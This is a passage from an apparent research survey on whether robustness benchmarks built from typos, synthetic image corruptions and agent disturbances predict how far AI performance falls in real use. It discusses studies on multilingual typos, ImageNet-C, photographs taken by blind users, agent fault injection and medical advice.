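On questions with right answers, the relationship can have the opposite shape. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, varied the share of words with a typing error from 6 to 100 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12 per cent of words contained an error, then fell steeply. When every word had one, models had lost 30 to 40 points on the GSM8K school maths problems. Scaling a 30-point loss down in proportion would predict a 3.6-point loss at 12 per cent, but Hu and colleagues found almost none.

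These results may differ from the FABLE verdicts because the tasks differ. A misspelled word in a maths problem is often easy to work out from the words around it. Ryu and colleagues argue that judging a response neutral depends on weighing all of it, while a single fragment can be enough to judge it biased. If so, a few typos could change a close verdict without making the text hard to understand.

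Hu and colleagues also found that errors do more harm when they are concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20 per cent of words were about twice as harmful as one edit in each of 50 per cent, although the totals were similar, at 60 and 50 edits per 100 words. A benchmark that changes several letters per word may therefore be a poor guide to the harm done when people make one slip at a time, even if it changes a realistic share of words.

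In other tests with low densities of typos, losses in English were mostly small. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports scores for three families of open models, averaged over several tasks. With typos in 10 per cent of words, the English scores of Qwen models fell by 3.5 points and those of OLMo models by 1.7, while Gemma's rose by 1.1. Some losses in other languages were larger, such as 6.8 points for Gemma in Russian and 6.7 for Qwen in Bengali. Individual models can still lose a lot of accuracy in English, as Llama-3-8B did on MMLU.

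Hu and colleagues found that removing capitals and punctuation from otherwise clean questions also lowered scores, by an average of 1.8 points across six benchmarks. The largest drop was 4.5 points, on the HumanEval programming problems.

Many of these figures probably overstate the loss for models that reason at length before answering. Hu and colleagues found that allowing such reasoning recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to typing errors. Ryu and colleagues turned reasoning off for Qwen3 and Gemma, so the FABLE results don't show whether it would also make a judge's verdicts more stable.

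### Do human-like typos do less harm than random ones?

Human-like typos usually do somewhat less harm than random ones at the same density. In the cleanest comparison, Hu and colleagues replaced letters with either a neighbouring key or a random letter and kept everything else the same. Across five models and six benchmarks, neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by 3.07 points and random letters by 3.61. The difference is statistically significant but small, and neighbouring keys did slightly more harm on one of the maths benchmarks.

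The kind of typo matters more than which wrong letter appears. Averaged over the same benchmarks, swapping two adjacent letters lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, doubling a letter by 0.8 and leaving out a space by 0.4. All three leave every original letter in the text. A test that only replaces letters will therefore overestimate the harm from the usual mix of typos people make, even if every replacement is a neighbouring key.

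Two other methods are designed to imitate people more closely. MulTypo, which the multilingual study above used, is based on findings about how people type. It is more likely to alter longer words, never changes the first letter, replaces letters with their left or right neighbours on the keyboard, and swaps two letters only if different hands would type them. On average, English-speaking volunteers judged 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a program that made the same kinds of edit without the keyboard rules.

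WikiTypo instead takes errors from people's writing. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, searched the edit histories of Wikipedia articles for pairs of words that differed by one character, on the assumption that an editor had corrected a typo. The English list has 9,370 entries, which a program can insert into any text. The errors are real, but the program determines where they go and how many there are. The method also collects edits that were not spelling corrections, such as a change from "made" to "make".

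The MulTypo paper compares all three methods on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, in English, German, French and Hindi. The table gives the model's scores when 10 and 40 per cent of words contain errors. A higher score means less harm. MMMLU tests general knowledge and MGSM tests school maths, both in several languages.

| Task | Random, 10% | WikiTypo, 10% | MulTypo, 10% | Random, 40% | WikiTypo, 40% | MulTypo, 40% |
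|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| Belebele | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| MMMLU | 35.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 33.2 | 33.9 | 37.5 |
| MGSM | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |

Both human-like methods did much less harm than random typos in maths. On the other tasks the differences were mostly small. WikiTypo sometimes did more harm than random typos, and at a typo rate of 70 per cent it did so on every task except maths. In a separate comparison with Qwen3-4B, scores on maths and on Belebele, the reading test, were higher with MulTypo than with random typos, and the difference was statistically significant at all three rates. The difference was not significant at any rate for XNLI or MMMLU.

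The maths result may have little to do with keyboards, because MulTypo deliberately leaves numbers alone, whether written as digits or words. The description of the random program mentions no such protection, so it may have made some problems unsolvable. The comparison of real and random typos in *Unsure but Certain* has the same weakness.

The number of errors in each item also matters. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues inserted WikiTypo errors into about 14 per cent of the English words in two tests. On XNLI, which tests sentence inference, nine models lost between 5.3 and 10.6 points in English. On SNIPS, which asks what a user's request is for, the average loss across languages was below one point. The average XNLI item was three times as long as a SNIPS request, so it contained 3.8 errors rather than 1.3. SNIPS may also be easier to answer from a few intact words.

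One study seems to show that human errors reduce accuracy more than artificial ones. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on four sets of maths questions. Average accuracy was 68.8 per cent on the originals and 60.6 per cent with human errors from WikiTypo. It was 66.9 per cent on R²ATA, a benchmark whose designers chose typos to mislead models, and 65.2 per cent with the heaviest of three levels of random punctuation.

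But Alavi and colleagues did not hold the density equal. In their example WikiTypo question, 22 of the 52 words differ from the original, while their R²ATA example contains two typos. Many of the WikiTypo changes also turn one English word into another. "She eats three for breakfast" becomes "The eats three por breakfast", and "with four" becomes "Width four". The model's answer treated the three eggs as eaten by the ducks, left out the four used for muffins, and came to 26 dollars instead of 18, a mistake a person might also have made.

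Taking a majority vote among ten answers per question raised average accuracy to 78.9 per cent on the originals and 70.2 per cent with WikiTypo errors, but the gap of 8.7 points was slightly wider than the 8.2 points with a single answer. Alavi and colleagues suggest that a garbled question tends to produce the same misreading in every attempt, which a vote can't correct.

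## Do artificial image corruptions predict failures on real photographs?

Models that handle artificial blur better usually handle real blur better, so image-corruption benchmarks predict some failures. They are much worse at predicting how far accuracy will fall in real use, because they don't measure how often photographs are corrupted. They also leave out changes in framing, viewpoint and location, which can reduce accuracy more than blur does.

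### ImageNet-C and its missing weights

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test classifiers that assign each image to one of 1,000 categories, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Written as a formula, their definition of corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $f(c(x))$ is the classifier's answer after corruption $c$. The inner probability is accuracy under one corruption. The outer average uses the real-world frequency weights that ImageNet-C itself lacks.

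The benchmark's final score gives equal weight to all 15 corruption types and to the five severities within each type. It excludes unmodified images.

That score, the *mean corruption error* or mCE, compares a classifier with AlexNet, an early neural network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

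and the mCE is the average over the 15 types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others.

For example, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier from 2015, misclassified 61 per cent of images with defocus blur, averaged over the five severities. Its corruption error for that blur is 75 per cent, which implies that AlexNet misclassified about 81 per cent. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassifies 76.7 per cent of images.

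The mCE does not measure an accuracy drop either. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9 per cent of unmodified images and AlexNet 43.5 per cent, and defocus blur lowers their accuracy by about 37 and 38 points respectively. ResNet-50 therefore does better on blurred images almost entirely because it does better on unmodified ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also publish a relative score that compares these drops, on which they found negligible progress from AlexNet to the ResNet models.

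Adding realistic weights can change which model looks better. The table uses published results for two older classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, and invented frequencies that might suit a phone app. Each score is the model's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

| Condition | Invented frequency | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 80% | 69 | 63 |
| JPEG compression | 6% | 85 | 94 |
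| Defocus blur | 4% | 84 | 89 |
| Motion blur | 4% | 87 | 90 |
| Changed brightness | 4% | 69 | 68 |
| Gaussian noise | 2% | 87 | 89 |
| Ten other corruptions (average) | 0% | 86 | 90 |
| **Published mCE** | | **84.7** | **88.9** |
| **Score with invented frequencies** | | **72.0** | **68.1** |

VGG-19 makes fewer errors than ResNet-18 in the app, despite scoring worse on the benchmark, because most of the app's images are unmodified and VGG-19 is more accurate on those. With the same mix of corruptions, ResNet-18 would make fewer errors only if more than about 58 per cent of images were corrupted.

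The mix of corruptions matters too, because a model that resists one may not resist another. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in photographs, compared how much each corruption harmed different models. Only one of the 253 pairs of corruptions had a rank correlation above 0.9.

ImageNet-C may also exaggerate harm because it gives models no chance to adapt to a corruption. A survey, *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), quotes a paper by Schneider and co-authors, which argues that the benchmark therefore underestimates robustness in many applications. For example, a security camera with a dirty lens produces the same corruption all day, so its software could adapt.

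### A thousand blurry photographs

To check whether results on ImageNet-C match those on real corruption, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet category names with the word "blurry". They tested ten classifiers on this set, called Real Blurry Images, and compared the results with the average over ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. The table shows six of the ten. AugMix and DeepAugment are methods of training on distorted images, with different distortions from those in ImageNet-C.

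| Classifier | Error, unmodified ImageNet | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50 with more training data | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50 with both methods | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152, a larger model | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

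The last two columns have a correlation of 0.87 across all ten classifiers. General ability doesn't explain the whole pattern, because ResNet-50 trained with both methods is slightly worse than plain ResNet-50 on unmodified images, yet its error rate on real blur is 7 points lower.

However, the same training cut errors on synthetic blur by 20 points, nearly three times as much as on real blur. The most robust model on ImageNet-C was also the most robust on real blur, but its advantage there was much smaller. Several of the smaller differences on real blur could also be due to chance, since an error rate measured on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

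These results only partly support the upper-bound reading. Synthetic blur was harder than real blur for plain ResNet-50, but easier for the model trained with both methods. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different photographs, and there are no sharp versions of the Flickr photographs from which to calculate a drop. Still, it suggests that a synthetic test can stop being a worst case once developers train models to withstand artificial distortions.

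### New photographs without obvious corruption

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 classifiers in 213 settings, including 38 kinds of synthetic corruption and several sets of unmodified photographs that differ from ImageNet's. One of these sets was ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' reproduction of the original test set.

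Better classifiers tend to score higher on every test set, so Taori and colleagues measured *effective robustness*, which is accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary score would predict:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is the trend among models trained without special attention to robustness. If models with 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet usually score 68 per cent on the new photographs, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy that scores 70 per cent on them has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

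Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to the new photographs in ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation. Training on far more data sometimes helped, but the best result only narrowed the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

The blur results from Hendrycks and colleagues are compatible with this work, although their paper presents them as contradicting it. Real Blurry Images contains the same kind of corruption as the synthetic test. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary new photographs, so being able to recognize blurred objects has little chance to help. Together, the findings suggest that robustness to a synthetic corruption carries over to its natural counterpart, but often not to other changes.

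Robustness to artificial corruptions sometimes carries over to other kinds of images. Taori and colleagues found that training with AugMix and DeepAugment together gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects that Hendrycks and colleagues built. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. In Taori and colleagues' results, robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur was among the better predictors of robustness to new sets of photographs, but training models on those corruptions did not make them substantially more robust to such sets.

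### Larger losses that a blur test misses

Hendrycks and colleagues tested several changes that no ImageNet-C corruption imitates. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognize types of business, such as bakeries and banks, from street photographs taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico. It got 27.2 per cent of new photographs from those countries wrong. The error rate was 28.6 per cent on photographs from an older camera system, but 56.7 per cent on storefronts in France. Training with AugMix reduced the error rate in France by only 1.3 points, and training with DeepAugment raised it by 2.4 points.

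Accuracy fell even further on artistic renditions. ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.9 per cent on photographs to 63.9 per cent on ImageNet-R. The score of a model that identifies clothing fell most when garments were small or heavily hidden, from 77.6 to about 40 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Suppose the storefront model loses 20 points when a program blurs every photograph, but only 5 per cent of real photographs are that blurry. By the mixture formula, blur lowers accuracy in use by about 1 point, a twentieth of the drop in the test. If the company then launches in France, accuracy there falls by 29.5 points even without blur. The 20-point drop was an upper bound on the harm from blur, but not on the model's total loss.

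### Taking the same picture again

A fairer comparison between synthetic and real corruption would start from the same images. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them, switching the room lights on and off and varying the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. A later set uses printed images, which *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes as more realistic because they reflect the room's light, whereas a screen emits its own.

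A test set made with real cameras can still contain badly degraded images more often than ordinary photography does. About 182,000 of the screen photographs used manual settings, many of them poorly suited to the light, and only 20,000 used automatic exposure, as most people do. Some photographs lost essential features of the object. An average over the whole set would therefore overstate the loss of accuracy in ordinary photography, just as an average over ImageNet-C does.

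Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used 1,000 of these images to test whether synthetic corruptions can identify which images classifiers will get wrong when a real camera photographs them. They ran 44 classifiers on each image under nine synthetic corruptions at two severities. For each image that a classifier got right before corruption, they averaged the probability it gave the correct label across the corrupted versions, and they treated the image as risky if that average was low.

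The fifth of images with the riskiest synthetic scores contained 67 per cent of the failures on screen photographs and 45 per cent of those on prints, compared with about 20 per cent for a random fifth. Under a simpler ranking, by the classifier's confidence in the original image, the riskiest fifth contained 58 and 36 per cent. The method worked less well when Wei and colleagues swapped the synthetic scores among images of the same category, so the scores held information about individual images beyond their category.

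These figures cover only the milder camera settings, where the classifiers averaged at least 40 per cent accuracy. Even there, a tester who checked only the riskiest fifth would miss a third of the failures on screens and more than half of those on prints.

### Do the older findings still hold?

Recent studies support both older findings. Models often rank in roughly the same order on synthetic tests as on similar natural corruptions, but the match varies widely by corruption type, and other natural changes can produce a different order.

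*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) studied models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. It compared their scores on artificially corrupted scenes with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. It used only the middle of the five corruption severities, because earlier work had found the mildest too weak and the strongest too strong.

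| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it represents. Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers do not need to collect real images of such conditions, because a correlation shows only that models with higher scores on one test tend to have higher scores on the other. A benchmark that showed twice each model's real drop in performance could still correlate perfectly with those drops. The correlation also uses raw scores, so part of it probably reflects some models being better in all conditions.

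*CrowdCC* matches its synthetic rain and snow to real weather photographs on a few measures of appearance, to make their severity more realistic. It does not test whether models rank in the same order on real weather as on the synthetic images.

Other kinds of natural change still give different rankings from artificial corruptions. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), the order of three training methods on natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C, although two of the methods had only one training run each in that comparison.

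The biggest change since 2019 is in the training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that the huge image collections used to train current models already contain blur, noise and compression like ImageNet-C's, and that scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. High scores therefore no longer show that a model can handle corruptions it has never seen, though they are still relevant to ordinary use, where most corruptions will be familiar. Li and colleagues built a replacement with six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding an image from small pictures of similar colour. It tests how a model handles unfamiliar distortions, but almost no user will send such an image.

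### Photographs by blind users

Vision-language models, which respond to images in words, still lose a lot of accuracy on poor photographs. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind people. A description counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. The table shows accuracy for three of the models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

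| Problem with the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% |

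ImageNet-C covers blur but not bad framing or rotation, and at least 770 of the 1,130 low-quality photographs were badly framed. Newer synthetic tests include more types of corruption. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), for example, adds geometric distortions.

Combinations of flaws matter for photographs, as they do for text. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 20 points lower with blur alone, 9 points lower with rotation alone, and 41 points lower with both. Only 75 photographs had both, so the 12 points beyond the sum of the separate drops could be chance. With blur and framing problems together, the drop was larger than with either alone but smaller than the sum of the two, so a test of blur alone would understate the loss on photographs with both.

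Each row contains different products, some of which may be harder to identify even in a clear photograph, so the gaps between rows are not paired drops. The numbers of photographs also don't show how often each problem occurs, because Garg and colleagues selected only images that nearly all reviewers considered clear or nearly all considered flawed. They also removed photographs that most reviewers could not recognize, but a blind user may have no way to tell that a photograph is unrecognizable before sending it.

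## When can performance in use fall further than the benchmark shows?

A test that perturbs every example can still understate how far performance falls in use. An agent may face several disturbances during one task, and a service may receive more urgent messages than the test contains. Average accuracy also misses some harm, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others and a person can deliberately choose a damaging input.

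### Agents that meet disturbances at many steps

An AI agent works through a task in steps, for example by searching a mailbox, opening a file and sending a reply. Suppose a task takes 20 steps. Each step has a 5 per cent chance of a disturbance, such as a tool that times out, and each disturbance has a 10 per cent chance of ruining the task. A step therefore ruins the task 0.5 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the share of tasks lost is

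$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.10)^{20} = 9.5\%.$$

A benchmark that disturbs one step in every run would show a loss of 10 per cent. If a run in use has 20 steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of being disturbed, the loss stays just within that upper bound, but only because such a run has one disturbance on average, the same number as in the benchmark. From 22 steps onwards, the loss in use is larger than the benchmark's.

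| Steps in the task | Average disturbances per run | Tasks lost in use | Loss in a one-disturbance benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 20 | 1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 40 | 2 | 18.2% | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 39.4% | 10% |

This benchmark perturbs every run ($p = 1.0$ per run), but only one of the 20 steps in each. If it perturbed every step ($p = 1.0$ per step), the measured loss would be 88 per cent, which is a safe upper bound on the loss in use but far too high to be useful.

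The mixture formula also underestimates the loss here. Multiplying the benchmark's 10 per cent drop by the 5 per cent chance of a disturbance at each step gives 0.5 per cent, which is the loss from a single step. Using the share of runs with at least one disturbance, 64 per cent, gives 6.4 per cent, which is still too low because many of those runs contain more than one.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls the assumption of independent steps "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Toby Ord found in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute of task fitted agents' results well, but concluded in 2026 that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing short tasks with long ones can't show whether the risk falls, because tasks also differ in how risky they are. Suppose half of all tasks are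 immune to disturbances, and each disturbance has a 20 per cent chance of ruining a task in the other half. The benchmark would still show a 10 per cent loss, but the agent would lose 32 per cent of its 100-step tasks instead of 39 per cent.

Some agent benchmarks inject only one fault per run. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks. Even without a fault, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. When a tool went missing, agents reached the expected state in 39.9 per cent of runs. Timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values had no clear effect. But each fault happened once and the tools then worked normally, so an agent whose tools time out every few calls could do worse than these results show.

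More faults can cause much larger drops in performance, depending on the task. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), an agent's success rate at activating a customer account fell from 92 per cent with few faults to 64 per cent with many. On an invoice task, the same agent succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time at every fault level. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) used a deliberately heavy mix of faults, many of them permanent, and average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

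Agents often fail to correct an early mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 95 failed runs. The error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the agents later saw or wrote something that contradicted the error, but in most of those runs no agent acted on the evidence. The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

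### AgentPerturb

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested a wider range of disturbances. They altered one of four things that an agent relies on:

- the user's request
- the procedures for the task
- the context carried over from earlier conversation
- the descriptions of the tools

For each, they either removed needed information, added irrelevant information or made something incorrect. That gives 12 kinds of perturbation.

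The study tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that use several software applications. Each task appeared once unchanged and once with each kind of perturbation.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
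| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

Every model scored lower on the perturbed tasks, but the differences between models are less certain. Each original task ran only once per model, so on Toolathlon one lucky success adds 4 points to the original score.

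Scores also leave out the extra tokens a model uses to recover from a disturbance. One model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73 per cent more tokens on average in successful runs when perturbed. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase. When failed runs are counted as well, the model completed 44 per cent fewer tasks per million tokens. A company's bill could therefore rise sharply even if the model's success rate fell only slightly.

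The smallest edits to the tools did the most harm. Rewriting a tool's description lowered Hunyuan's success by 21 points, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by about 5. These figures are rough because each comes from about 20 edits. But Kraishan found a similar weakness to faults that, like a false description, produce no error message. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value.

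Xu and colleagues applied each kind of perturbation separately, so their average sets no limit on the loss when a user leaves out a detail and the agent is also following an outdated procedure. Lia and Dipta (2026) tested a combination in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They planted four hazards in an agent's working environment, such as a failed payment or a message from a contact that contradicts the user. With all four present, the average success rate of 16 models fell by 38.2 points, from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent. The worst hazard alone lowered it by 31.8 points, and the four separate drops add up to 67.3 points. As with some mixtures of typing errors, the largest single drop was too low to serve as an upper bound, while the sum was a valid bound but far above the actual drop.

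### Patients whose messages differ from the test

People who make more errors may also ask harder or more serious questions. This can push the accuracy drop in use above the upper bound only if the test contains too few of those questions.

Suppose 20 per cent of a medical benchmark's messages are urgent. Typos lower accuracy by 20 points on those and by 2 points on routine messages, so the overall drop, $D$, is 5.6 points. If 60 per cent of a clinic's messages are urgent, and all of those but none of the routine ones contain typos, accuracy there falls by 12 points, more than twice the benchmark's figure.

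Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied how the style of a patient's message changes medical advice. They used nine rules to alter 61 messages about cancer, written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. A program created typos by inserting or replacing letters at 3 per cent of character positions, and changed spacing by inserting one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5 per cent. A language model rewrote messages to sound uncertain or to sound "colorful", with added exclamations and words like "really". It also swapped or removed references to the patient's gender. The other rules changed capital letters or replaced full stops with exclamation marks.

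The typo test's error rate is close to the 2.34 per cent that Palin and colleagues found among phone typists, so the test is unrealistic mainly because it puts errors into every message.

Four models, including GPT-4, answered each message. A language model then recorded whether the reply told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or have a test or referral. Rerunning the original messages also changed some answers, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted that rate of change. The table shows the remaining effect on advice about managing at home, in percentage points. The last column counts only changes towards home care that went against clinicians' judgement.

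| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

MIT News mixed up these two kinds of change in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. It reported that suggestions to manage at home rose by 7 to 9 per cent, but in the paper that range describes changes in either direction.

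Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, even though more patients who needed care were advised to stay home. Accuracy gives an unnecessary appointment and a missed illness the same weight, so a drop in unnecessary appointments can offset a rise in missed illnesses.

The average also doesn't show a difference between women and men. With extra spaces, the models made about 7 per cent more errors for female patients than for male ones. Under most of the nine rules, advice about visiting a clinician changed more often for women, and the models more often wrongly told women not to go. The loss for women can therefore exceed an upper bound calculated for all patients.

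In a separate test with 1,333 medical cases, some presented as conversations, the perturbations did lower accuracy, by about 7 per cent on average.

A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view on 91.7 per cent of the original decisions, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points with colourful language. The rewriting might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, averaged over changes of tone and gender. The physicians' own accuracy barely changed, partly because of how the researchers selected the cases.

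In this study, the models instead recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and perturbation tended to make this worse. Together, the two studies give good evidence that wording affects medical advice, but not that it always pushes patients towards less care. They also can't show whether patients who make more typos are more seriously ill, because the researchers decided which messages to alter.

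### Answers that change in both directions

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how far gains and losses on individual questions cancel out. They asked each question 20 times on its own and 20 times after about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, which contained no information about the answer. They then compared the model's chance of answering correctly in each case.

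If $\Delta_i$ is the change in that chance on question $i$, the average of $\Delta_i$ is the usual change in accuracy. The average of $|\Delta_i|$, which the researchers call *instability*, counts gains and losses alike. They also averaged the drop over the tenth of questions where it was largest. Random variation would inflate both measures, so they estimated how large each would be with no real effect and subtracted that estimate.

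| Model and test | Accuracy without filler | Change in accuracy | Instability | Drop on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its chance of answering correctly fell by almost 20 percentage points on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

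The size of the losses follows from the two averages. The accuracy drop is losses minus gains, and instability is losses plus gains, so

$$\text{losses} = \frac{\text{instability} + D}{2}.$$

For Mistral-Large-3, this gives losses of about 7 points and gains of about 4, for the published net drop of 3. If irrelevant text accompanied only the questions it harmed, the model would lose about 7 points in use, more than twice $D$. The mathematical bound does not hold in this case because perturbing the remaining inputs would have raised accuracy.

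The fragile questions would be hard to identify in advance. On MMLU-Pro, the changes on individual questions had an average correlation of zero between models, so a question that becomes harder for one model may not become harder for another. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its answer would change, but not whether it would improve.

The effect doesn't depend on thousands of made-up words, which users don't normally paste in. GPT-5.4 was also unstable after random web pages and after a series of unrelated questions and answers, and even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect. Most of the results come from models with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its drop on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

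### Inputs that someone chooses on purpose

A random perturbation may be harmless even when a more damaging one is available. If $d_i(t)$ is the loss on item $i$ under perturbation $t$, a random test and a person who picks the worst perturbation for each item produce different averages:

$$D_{\text{random}} = E_i\big[E_t[d_i(t)]\big], \qquad D_{\text{chosen}} = E_i\big[\max_t d_i(t)\big].$$

The classifier described earlier got one image wrong under 5 of 100 random perturbations. If every image were like that, accuracy would drop by 5 points in a random test at $p = 1.0$, but someone who chose the perturbation for each image could make the classifier fail every time. Since $p$ is 1.0 in both cases, it does not distinguish random perturbations from chosen ones.

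Some code benchmarks count the worst result from several random versions of each example, but this only partly closes the gap between the drop they measure and the drop in use. Five random versions would include one of the damaging perturbations only about 23 per cent of the time.

Someone with no malicious intent might reword a request until the system gives the answer they want. The maximum loss over all perturbations can still overstate the loss in real use, because most people can't try every version or see which ones work. But when someone gains from a wrong answer, the loss they cause can exceed the average over random perturbations.

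### Broken bounds and different quantities

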